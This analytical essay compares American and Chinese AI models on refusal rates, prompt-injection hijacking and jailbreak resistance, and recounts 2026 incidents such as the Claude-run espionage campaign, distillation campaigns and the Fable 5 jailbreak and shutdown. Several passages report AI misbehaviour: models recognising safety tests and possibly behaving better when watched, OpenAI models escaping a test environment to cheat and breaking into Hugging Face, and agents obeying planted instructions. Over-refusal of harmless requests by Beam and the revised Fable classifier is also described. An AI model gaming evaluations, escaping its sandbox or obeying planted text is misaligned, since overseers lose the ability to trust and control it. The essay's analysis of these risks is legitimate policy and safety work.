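Most comparisons set closed American models against open-weight Chinese ones, so they can't separate the effect of nationality from that of openness. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is more useful here because it compares only open-weight models. Reflection AI is an American company, and Beam is its own model. The first two columns below show how often each model refused harmful requests or steered the conversation to something safer (higher is better). The third and fourth show how often a message hidden in an agent's data hijacked the agent, and how often an agent went along with a malicious user over a long conversation (lower is better).

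| Model | Biological weapons: refused | Hacking: refused | Hijacked | Helped a malicious user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Western** | | | | |
| Beam | 83.3% | 88.9% | 3.1% | 14.5% |
| Muse Glimmer | 87.4% | 87.8% | 3.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.1% | 81.2% | 32.5% | 47.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 67.1% | 82.8% | 1.2% | 44.1% |
| Inkling 1T | 63.5% | 80.2% | 43.4% | 37.0% |
| **Chinese** | | | | |
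| Kimi K3 | 63.0% | 67.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 65.7% | 65.2% | 0.1% | 9.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 61.1% | 79.6% | 0.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.5% | 48.8% | 0.9% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.9% | 77.4% | 0.0% | 4.4% |

The Western models refused harmful questions more often, though sometimes only slightly. The newer Chinese models were usually harder to hijack and less likely to help a malicious user, though the malicious-user test left out hacking and weapons of mass destruction. Chinese models have improved quickly. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, the predecessor of V4.1 Flash, refused only 24.4% of the biological weapons requests, and the hidden message hijacked it 17.9% of the time.

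Beam's own refusal scores deserve little weight because Reflection AI designed the test and trained Beam with a similar scoring system. Beam also refused nearly a fifth of the harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects, so part of its high score comes from refusing too much. An outside test from the biosecurity group SecureBio gives a better comparison of the models. On 398 high-risk biology requests, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%. The others, which included two Western models and all the Chinese ones, each refused 35.9% or less.

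Bias is less of a concern in Reflection AI's hijacking results, since most of the Chinese models beat its own. But it tested every model with one fixed message, which is easier to resist than an attacker who adapts. Nemotron 3 Ultra also looks safer than it is because it completed few tasks of any kind. GPT-OSS-120B came out in August 2025, well before the Chinese models in the table.

Anyone who deploys an agent can also do a lot to protect it. When Reflection AI added a short instruction telling agents to treat the content they read as information and never as orders, the success rate of hijackings fell from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling 1T and from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B.

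The company also ran a small trial to test whether weaker biology safeguards help novices. Twenty people without science backgrounds had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The Kimi K3 group had a higher average score, but one person earned about 85% of its points, and the difference was not statistically significant. Low refusal rates are a warning sign, but this trial gives no reason to think that either model could enable a beginner to make bioweapons competently.

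### How fair are the comparisons?

CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without extra filters. It tested the safeguards of American models with their system-level filters on, as customers would get them. CAISI discloses this difference and warns that tests of the Chinese companies' own online services might give different results.

CAISI's comparison is the right one for a buyer choosing between an American online service and a Chinese model to run in-house. It is a poor test of whose models have better safety training, because the American models had a second layer of protection. But CAISI favored the Chinese models in another respect by leaving their built-in refusals in place, although anyone with the weights can remove them.

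The missing filters don't explain everything, since Struppek and colleagues got their results through DeepSeek's official service. American open-weight models can also fail under repeated attacks. Reflection AI hired the security company Gray Swan to attack Beam, with up to 200 attempts at each scenario. The attacks eventually succeeded in most of the scenarios about hacking, influence campaigns and hijacking, but in fewer than half of those about biological and chemical weapons. A single jailbreak that was already public worked on V4 Pro almost every time. The two tests used different scenarios, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the results suggest that an open-weight model can be harder to jailbreak than V4 Pro.

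CAISI also works for one side of the rivalry. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and its stated role includes helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". When it published the DeepSeek study, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". This gives CAISI a reason to choose tests on which Chinese models do badly. However, it also published GLM-5.2's perfect score against public hijacking attacks, which didn't support the case for American dominance, and outside researchers have confirmed that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak. CAISI's political purpose is a better reason to doubt the officials' summaries than to doubt its measurements.

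A newer problem in both countries is that some models can tell when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and might behave better than they would in ordinary use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes experiments by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. The models faced fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing the test to doing so almost as often as American models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80% on this measure.

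A model can recognize a test and still behave as it always would, so this doesn't prove that the Chinese models cheated. But it makes good results harder to trust, and newer models may appear to improve partly because they recognize more tests. Researchers usually look for signs of test awareness in what a model writes, so they would miss a model that recognized a test without mentioning it. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that ordinary evaluations may not detect how Chinese models' behavior and security differ. That could be true, but hidden behavior is equally hard to rule out in an American model.

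### What developers publish

Outside tests cover only a few well-known models, so buyers of the rest depend on what developers disclose. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had results available by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

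Companies may have tested their models privately, so the lack of published results doesn't prove that they did no testing. The total also goes back to 2021, when few people anywhere were publishing such results. Nobody seems to have published a matching count for American companies, so the 3.6% can't show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones.

Leading American developers publish a lot about their flagship models. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.5 was 153 pages long and OpenAI's report on GPT-5 was 60. But a fair measure of how much American developers publish would also include minor releases and the models of smaller companies. The long reports are also hard to compare because Anthropic and OpenAI measure resistance to attack differently.

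Published test results can also make a model seem more secure than it is. In its safety report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic judged that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", but a bypass later led to Fable 5's withdrawal. Publishing the assessment still helped because it gave outsiders a specific claim to check.

### Racing, open release or inexperience?

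Open release explains part of the security gap, because a developer can't filter or repair the copies that other people run. But it doesn't explain why an old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek's own service, or why Western open-weight models refuse dangerous questions more often than Chinese ones.

Chinese developers also have less money, and safety work takes staff and computing power. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to CAISI. But money can't be the whole explanation, because Google has far more of it and Gemini 2.5 Pro was still the easiest model to hijack in the competition. Blocking a jailbreak that is already on social media should also be cheap.

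Inexperience fits better with how quickly the models improved. Of the competition's successful attacks, 16% worked on Google's next model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek made similar progress between V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash. American companies have also had better chances to learn. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta were among the partners in the hijacking competition, which received the full set of attacks on their own models.

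Racing is the hardest explanation to establish. American companies are racing too, and some of them have the strongest safeguards, so racing alone can't explain a difference between the countries. But it could help explain one if companies that are behind cut more corners than leaders, as they sometimes do in the theoretical model by Stafford and colleagues. The best evidence would be that a Chinese company knew its safeguards were weak and released a model anyway to keep up.

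Z.ai's actions in August, however, suggest that it did not care only about speed. The company warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. But the delay seems to have achieved little, since GLM-5.3 refused nothing in Irregular's tests. In Reflection AI's tests, it refused 65.2% of harmful hacking requests, compared with 71.7% for GLM-5.2.

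Other Chinese companies have since become more cautious. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax left some abilities out of the public version of its M4 model and would offer them only to approved Chinese research institutions. In tests, M4 had successfully attacked the company's own systems. DeepSeek published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Independent tests of the next releases will show whether these measures work.

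Open release is also part of the race, because Chinese companies give models away partly to win users from American companies. The China Media Project argues that Beijing is too committed to open source as a national strategy to abandon it for safety. MiniMax's restrictions suggest that some caution is possible without abandoning it entirely.

Competition for customers may even have made Chinese models harder to hijack, since hijacking harms the people who pay for a model. The newest ones have become very good at resisting at least the known attacks. They still lag in refusing to help with biological weapons, which would harm people who are not customers. But Western developers of open-weight models want the same customers, and some of their models are much easier to hijack, so market pressure can't be the only cause.

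## Why would a flaw in one country's model matter more because of the rivalry?

The rivalry between the United States and China could add to the harm from a flaw in one country's AI model. The other country might use the flawed model for its own attacks, get into organizations that depend on the model, or copy it. The other country might also mistake an accident for an attack, or suffer along with everyone else if a very capable system escaped control. A flaw can hurt people even without the rivalry, since criminals also use jailbreaks and hijacked agents.

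### A rival state could use the model

A frontier model can now do much of the skilled work of spying through computer networks. Safeguards are supposed to stop it from doing that work for foreign spies. If the spies get past the safeguards, they gain abilities that their own country's models may not have yet.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company found that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

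The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defenses. They split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, and gave these to several copies of Claude at once. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen login details and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

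Claude also slowed the operators down by reporting login details that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which has the records and also advocates tougher policies toward China. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogs hacking campaigns, describes the group more cautiously, as having a "likely China nexus".

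One objection is that China could have carried out the hacking without Claude. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, and a capable state can hire people to run them. By the summer of 2026, China could also download GLM-5.2, a strong hacking model with weak safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that free software now reproduces much of the system the spies had to build themselves.

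Yet people in China still went to some trouble to use Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer there. One user, whom Anthropic linked to Chinese military research institutions, built software for planning attacks on air defenses and changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The same user ran another model on an internal network, so Claude must have offered something that model didn't. In a separate case, a group in Changsha that included two undergraduates used Claude to search for unknown flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

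A jailbreak of an American model therefore gives China roughly whatever abilities that model has beyond the best Chinese model. In hacking, the gap is a few months. Access to those abilities could still be valuable, because a software flaw that only the newest models can find is useful until someone repairs it. But Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the known cases don't show a rival using the best American systems.

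The argument is much weaker for flaws in Chinese models, because the American government has little use for a jailbroken Chinese model when it has access to better American ones. Such flaws mostly help criminals and less advanced states. *Red Lines* (2026), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report on the risks of Chinese AI, therefore argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far behind they are. A model that can run a cyberattack on its own is dangerous even if an American model could run a better one.

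CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. By June 2026, the department had published only three, all weeks or months late. The introduction to Huxiu's Chinese translation dismisses the threats in the report as material for lobbying the American government to suppress China. The warning about how people may use the report is fair, but it doesn't rebut the point about absolute ability, which applies equally to American models.

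There is less evidence that a rival could get useful help with biological weapons. Anthropic describes five cases of biological research that could have military uses, but it doesn't name the countries, so the cases can't count as evidence about China. In one, a platform serving virologists, some with links to military institutions, sent the requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. In another, Anthropic's filters limited a bird flu researcher to its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. Safeguards at one company may therefore slow a determined state laboratory without stopping it. Anthropic doesn't treat the cases as a sign that an attack is near.

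### A hijacked agent could give a rival a way in

Companies and public services give AI agents access to their email, files and internal systems. An agent that obeys hidden instructions gives that access to whoever planted them. A foreign intelligence service has the money and patience to plant such instructions in many places and wait. If thousands of organizations use the same easily hijacked model, a single technique might work against all of them.

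Criminals have already used this kind of attack on the AI industry. According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking group planted instructions in an automated system that one AI vendor used for testing. The system revealed its login details, including keys to models from several providers. The group then used similar techniques to attack about 30 AI companies in four days. It was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model but failed. The group was seeking money rather than spying, but a state could copy the method.

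CNAS argues that widespread use of Chinese models would give Chinese intelligence more ways to gain access, even if Beijing had not planned it. Its main evidence that these models can be hijacked is CAISI's 2025 study of DeepSeek. But the newest Chinese models resist known attacks about as well as any others, so this part of its argument has weakened quickly.

A more basic objection is that either country can exploit a flaw, so its importance depends mostly on who uses the model and what the model can access. Anyone who can get a message to a badly protected agent can try to hijack it, and the country that built the model has no special advantage unless it hid a weakness there on purpose. Chinese users are exposed too. In March 2026, according to CNAS, millions of people in China connected Chinese models to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. If those agents are easy to hijack,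 American spies have at least as much to gain as Chinese ones.

The supplier's nationality matters more when customers use an online service, because the company that runs it can see their data. In 2026 this exposed Chinese secrets to an American company. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, so the data leaked without any hijacking. One Moonshot customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, thought Kimi was analyzing surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu, but the footage went to Anthropic. It came from hundreds of cameras, some of them outside military sites. Requests that DeepSeek forwarded contained working login details for a Russian government database.

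### Copying could shrink the leader's lead

A country that is ahead has some time to test its models and prepare for what its rival will soon be able to do. If the rival can copy those models, it can catch up without repeating all the research. Poor security would then shrink the lead, as well as harm the people who use the model.

Stealing a model's weights is the most complete way to copy it, because the thief gets all of its abilities at once and needs only enough chips to run it. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Trade secrets can help a company build a model, but they don't give it a finished one. Still, if RAND is right that leading developers can't yet protect their weights against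 a determined state, a lead could disappear suddenly. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

A company can distill a stronger model without a break-in, by sending it a huge number of questions and training on the answers. Records of the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful, so American developers try to hide them. Anthropic says that Alibaba got around this by adding an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July 2026, and more than 12 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

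On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about the practice, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said these companies had been extracting abilities from American models since at least late 2024, and that this was the core of their development strategy. Moonshot alone had allegedly used 18 American models. The agencies thought leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the campaigns but did not direct them.

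China had already rejected similar charges. When the White House made them in April, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that, in talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

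They are right that the technique is standard, and the American agencies agree. Developers often distill their own large models into smaller ones. The American complaint is about doing it secretly, on a huge scale and against the owner's rules. Anthropic describes thousands of fake accounts, some of which used stolen credit cards and keys. Saying that everyone distills models doesn't answer that complaint. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American companies build products on Chinese open models. That doesn't answer the complaint either, because Chinese companies publish those models for others to use. American developers are in a weaker position when they complain about copying in general, since authors, artists and news organizations are suing them for training on copyrighted work.

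People also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Just Security reported that Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it part of the reason. According to Axios, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that abilities gained this way may not last once American companies get better at detecting distillation campaigns.

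The published evidence shows that distillation is widespread but not how much it improves Chinese models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and Anthropic counted requests. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the copied answers and comparing the two. Anthropic says its own experiments found large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but those weren't experiments on Chinese models. The wider gap that Ahmed reported in November might be a sign that the crackdown on distillation is working, but American chip controls could also have caused it.

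Through distillation, a company can learn from a rival model's answers and follow more closely, but it needs its own discoveries to get ahead. So distillation could explain why China is months rather than years behind, but it could hardly explain a Chinese lead.

The best evidence that security affects the race comes from Z.ai. Before it released GLM-5.3, the company tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic says that Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Z.ai's staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they thought were less well protected. GLM-5.3 was very good at hacking. Z.ai might have achieved that without copying, but its choice of targets suggests that one American company's strong safeguards do little to protect the country's lead if another's are weak. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*,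 doubted that the US government's plan to fight such copying would worry Chinese laboratories much.

Copying doesn't necessarily make the race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone can see how far ahead the leader is, a smaller lead leaves it less room for caution. But in Gan's model, laboratories slow down if none can keep its discoveries to itself, because there is less to win. Distillation probably fits the first model better, since it is slow and incomplete enough that being first is still an advantage. Distillation also spreads a model's abilities without its safeguards. According to Anthropic, a distilled model can become more capable in biology or hacking even when few of the copied answers are about those subjects.

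### An accident could look like an attack

During a military crisis, each government expects the other to attack its computers. AI agents can now break into computers without anyone telling them to. A government that detects a break-in can't see the intention behind it, so it might retaliate for something that nobody ordered.

Suppose the OpenAI models that escaped their test in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese state-owned cloud company instead of Hugging Face, while the American and Chinese navies were facing each other near Taiwan. Officials in Beijing would have traced the attack to an American company with close ties to the US government. Washington could have truthfully explained that the models were only trying to cheat on a test, but the explanation would have sounded absurd.

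Finding out who is responsible can take longer than a crisis allows. Anthropic needed ten days to map the Claude espionage campaign, even though it had records of what Claude had done. Hackers also run AI models on stolen keys, which makes their activity look like the key owner's. A government that sees only the damage would know less than Anthropic did and might have only hours to respond. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders would be under pressure while handling huge amounts of AI-generated information, some of it possibly false. They also think fear of a disarming first strike could make states quicker to fire, even if such a strike were impossible.

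*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents opposing views on the remedy. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other's AI can do, so a faster and more open race could make both safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads developers to cut corners. Both concerns apply to accidents that look like attacks, since haste makes accidents more likely and secrecy makes them harder to explain afterwards. But a fast, open race may be hard to achieve because competitors have good reasons to hide their progress.

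The best reason for doubt comes from James Fearon, another contributor to the same volume, who argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let one country destroy another's nuclear forces in a single strike or block every missile fired in return. If he is right, neither government has to shoot first to survive, and both can wait for the facts. States also tolerate a great deal of hacking. The Claude espionage campaign was a deliberate attack that reached government agencies, but it did not lead to war. Anthropic banned accounts and notified the authorities.

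That is reassuring about stolen files, but less so about a radar network that fails during a standoff. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, even when they are wrong. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that many Chinese defense experts had misgivings about using untrustworthy AI in military settings and thought their own army's testing was not good enough.

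The rivalry probably matters more here than in any other argument except the one about copying. If an American model broke into a Canadian power company by mistake, the two governments would almost certainly believe each other. The same accident at a Chinese power company could be very dangerous.

### Nobody gains if a very capable system escapes control

A future AI system might act against its developers, copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to shut it down. If neither country could stop it, the harm would spread beyond the country that built it. Neither country would then gain anything from such a failure in the other.

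Rendall and colleagues see the risk of losing control as the main difference from earlier arms races. States have long worried that a rival would overtake them or that competition would lead to war, but the weapons stayed under somebody's control. A superintelligent system that escaped control might dominate both countries.

This argument depends on its assumption about how capable the system is. The failures observed so far have mostly hurt particular companies, and their competitors can benefit. When OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, every other laboratory had two more weeks to catch up. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that models can leave a test environment and harm a bystander, but those models were far from able to defy two governments.

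It is also unclear when such a system might exist. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, whose combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that estimates have since moved much earlier. AI progress in 2026 makes the later dates look less plausible. But a system could outperform people at most tasks and still be possible to stop.

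Some leaders might still accept the danger if they hated losing as much as the teams with full enmity do in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but few real governments are likely to go that far. A more common mistake would be to treat a rival's loss of control as good news because the rival's earlier, smaller failures had been good news.

The rivalry could make this kind of disaster more likely by giving both sides a reason to hurry, but the disaster would be just as bad if the two countries were allies.

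### When is a rival's flaw an opportunity?

These arguments lead to opposite advice. Suppose American researchers find a serious flaw in a Chinese model. If the main concerns are spying and copying, an American agency has a reason to keep quiet and use the flaw. If the main concerns are a mistaken war and loss of control, it should want China to fix the flaw as soon as possible. Most types of failure involve some of both:

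| Failure | What a rival could gain | How it could hurt the rival too |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that gives hacking help | Help with its own attacks | Criminals can use the same jailbreak against it |
| Jailbreak that gives biological help | Probably little, if it has good laboratories | A disease can cross borders |
| Hijackable agent | Access to data and systems | Its own organizations may use the same model |
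| Stolen weights or distillation | Faster progress | It may copy abilities without the safeguards |
| Unreliable military system | An advantage in battle | A false alarm or mistaken strike could start a war |
| Loss of control | Time to catch up, if the failure is small | It suffers too, if the failure is large |

A failure is more likely to help a rival if somebody has to choose its target. A spy who hijacks an agent chooses which company to rob, so the country that controls the spy can benefit while staying safe. Hijacked agents and distillation are therefore mostly opportunities for a rival. Military accidents and severe loss of control are shared dangers, because nobody chooses the target of a false alarm or an escaped system.

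Help with biological weapons is the main exception. Someone has to decide to release an infectious disease, but after that nobody can control where it spreads. Fearon's greatest worry about advanced AI is that it could give individuals and small groups weapons that only states could build before. Such a group could use an American model to threaten China or a Chinese model to threaten the United States. Both governments therefore have reason to want strong safeguards against biological misuse on each other's models, even if they would exploit weaknesses in each other's email agents.

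Stolen weights can also be dangerous, because the thief copies the model's faults along with its abilities and probably knows less about those faults than the people who trained it. If a Chinese laboratory had stolen GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI canceled it, the laboratory would have gained an advanced model with safety problems that OpenAI had not yet made public.

A flaw can also become more dangerous as a model is put to new uses. An agent that leaks a company's email is useful to a foreign spy. If an army later uses that agent to help decide whether missiles are on their way, the spy's own country has good reason to want the flaw fixed. But reporting the flaw would mean losing a source of intelligence and might reveal how the spy found it.

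## What happened when American models failed in 2026?

Two leading American companies had safety failures in the summer of 2026. In June, researchers got past the safeguards on Anthropic's newest public model, and the US government forced the company to withdraw it. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers during a test. Neither failure directly helped China much. The government's response to the June failure probably helped Chinese companies more than the flaw itself did.

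### Anthropic releases Fable 5

In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. On June 9 it released two versions of a newer model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used.

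The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also made them block many harmless requests, so that a user who found a small gap would probably reach only harmless material. Before the launch, American and British government testers and private groups spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic warned that no model was likely to resist every jailbreak.

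Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a narrower jailbreak. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, Fortune (2026) reported.

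### The shutdown

On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get a license before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes (2026). *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick did cite the general danger that foreign military intelligence services could use the models, and that Reuters named China and Russia as examples.

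The order still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone worldwide that night. When Amodei called to discuss the order's effect, Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### Recklessness, a misunderstanding or politics?

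A senior administration official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of President Trump's new executive order on AI, and they thought the company brushed off their concerns. According to Fortune, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused.

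Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had given no details in their first call and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Both sides could be telling the truth, since a company can refuse to withdraw a model and still be willing to fix it.

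The two sides also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Officials told Fox Business that it gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Other security experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration.

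Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, but it is more specific than anything the government has made public. An American official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected Anthropic's early fixes as inadequate. Anthropic reports that CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because strong safeguards can still have a gap that needs repair. But they make a worldwide shutdown look like an excessive response to this gap.

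Critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it would not let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Two days after the shutdown, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever", according to Fortune. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether the government wanted safety or to crush a company it disliked. Sacks denied that the shutdown was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

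The best evidence of a political motive is that the government left other companies' models alone, although some could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do. An official told Axios that those models didn't reach the level of danger set by Mythos, which is a reasonable explanation if the government feared what a worse jailbreak might unlock. A political motive is also less likely because the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors and the White House had been repairing its relationship with the company. Haste and distrust therefore seem a better explanation than revenge. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that people involved blamed personality clashes and a government struggling to keep up for a blunt response where a precise one would have worked.

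The Commerce Department extended export controls to AI models with little legal process. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reported. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the move unprecedented. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questioned whether answering a foreign user's prompt counts as an export. In May 2025, the administration had scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have created an export category for model weights.

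### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and several agencies joined the technical talks. On June 26 Lutnick let approved organizations and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The approved list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

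Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also interrupted more ordinary programming work, because blocked requests went to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that the model had become worse and now censored basic biology questions.

The company also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick reports of significant jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help developing a voluntary standard for the whole industry. Some of this continued work begun nearly two years earlier.

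Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure because so many other models could do the same thing. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a scale, having just had its product recalled, but governments need one too because they otherwise have no agreed way to tell a minor fault from an emergency.

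### Did China gain from the shutdown?

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after Anthropic's models went offline. For the next two weeks, Fable 5 was unavailable outside Anthropic, while anyone with enough hardware could run GLM-5.2, a strong Chinese model. Z.ai could not have trained a model in four days, so the shutdown didn't cause the release, but it may have brought GLM-5.2 more attention.

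There is some evidence that customers switched to Chinese models, but it is weak. In June, Anthropic's share of traffic fell and GLM's rose on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, while total traffic grew. But Chinese models' share of usage there had already been rising, from about 2% in mid-2025 to more than half by June 2026, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. GLM-5.2 was also new and cheap, so it would have attracted some users anyway. Few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the four days before it disappeared, and Anthropic's other models kept working.

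Broader business data show no mass departure of customers. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison cites spending records from companies that use Ramp, a payment card provider. In July, after Fable 5 had returned, these companies spent more on the older Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 than on Fable 5, probably because of its high price. Willison also notes that Anthropic declared a profit for the second quarter, when most of the shutdown took place, and expected another in the third, calculated by the same method. Anthropic told investors that 6,000 customers were each spending at least $100,000 a year. We can't tell from these figures how much it would have earned without the shutdown, but any loss was small enough for the company to absorb.

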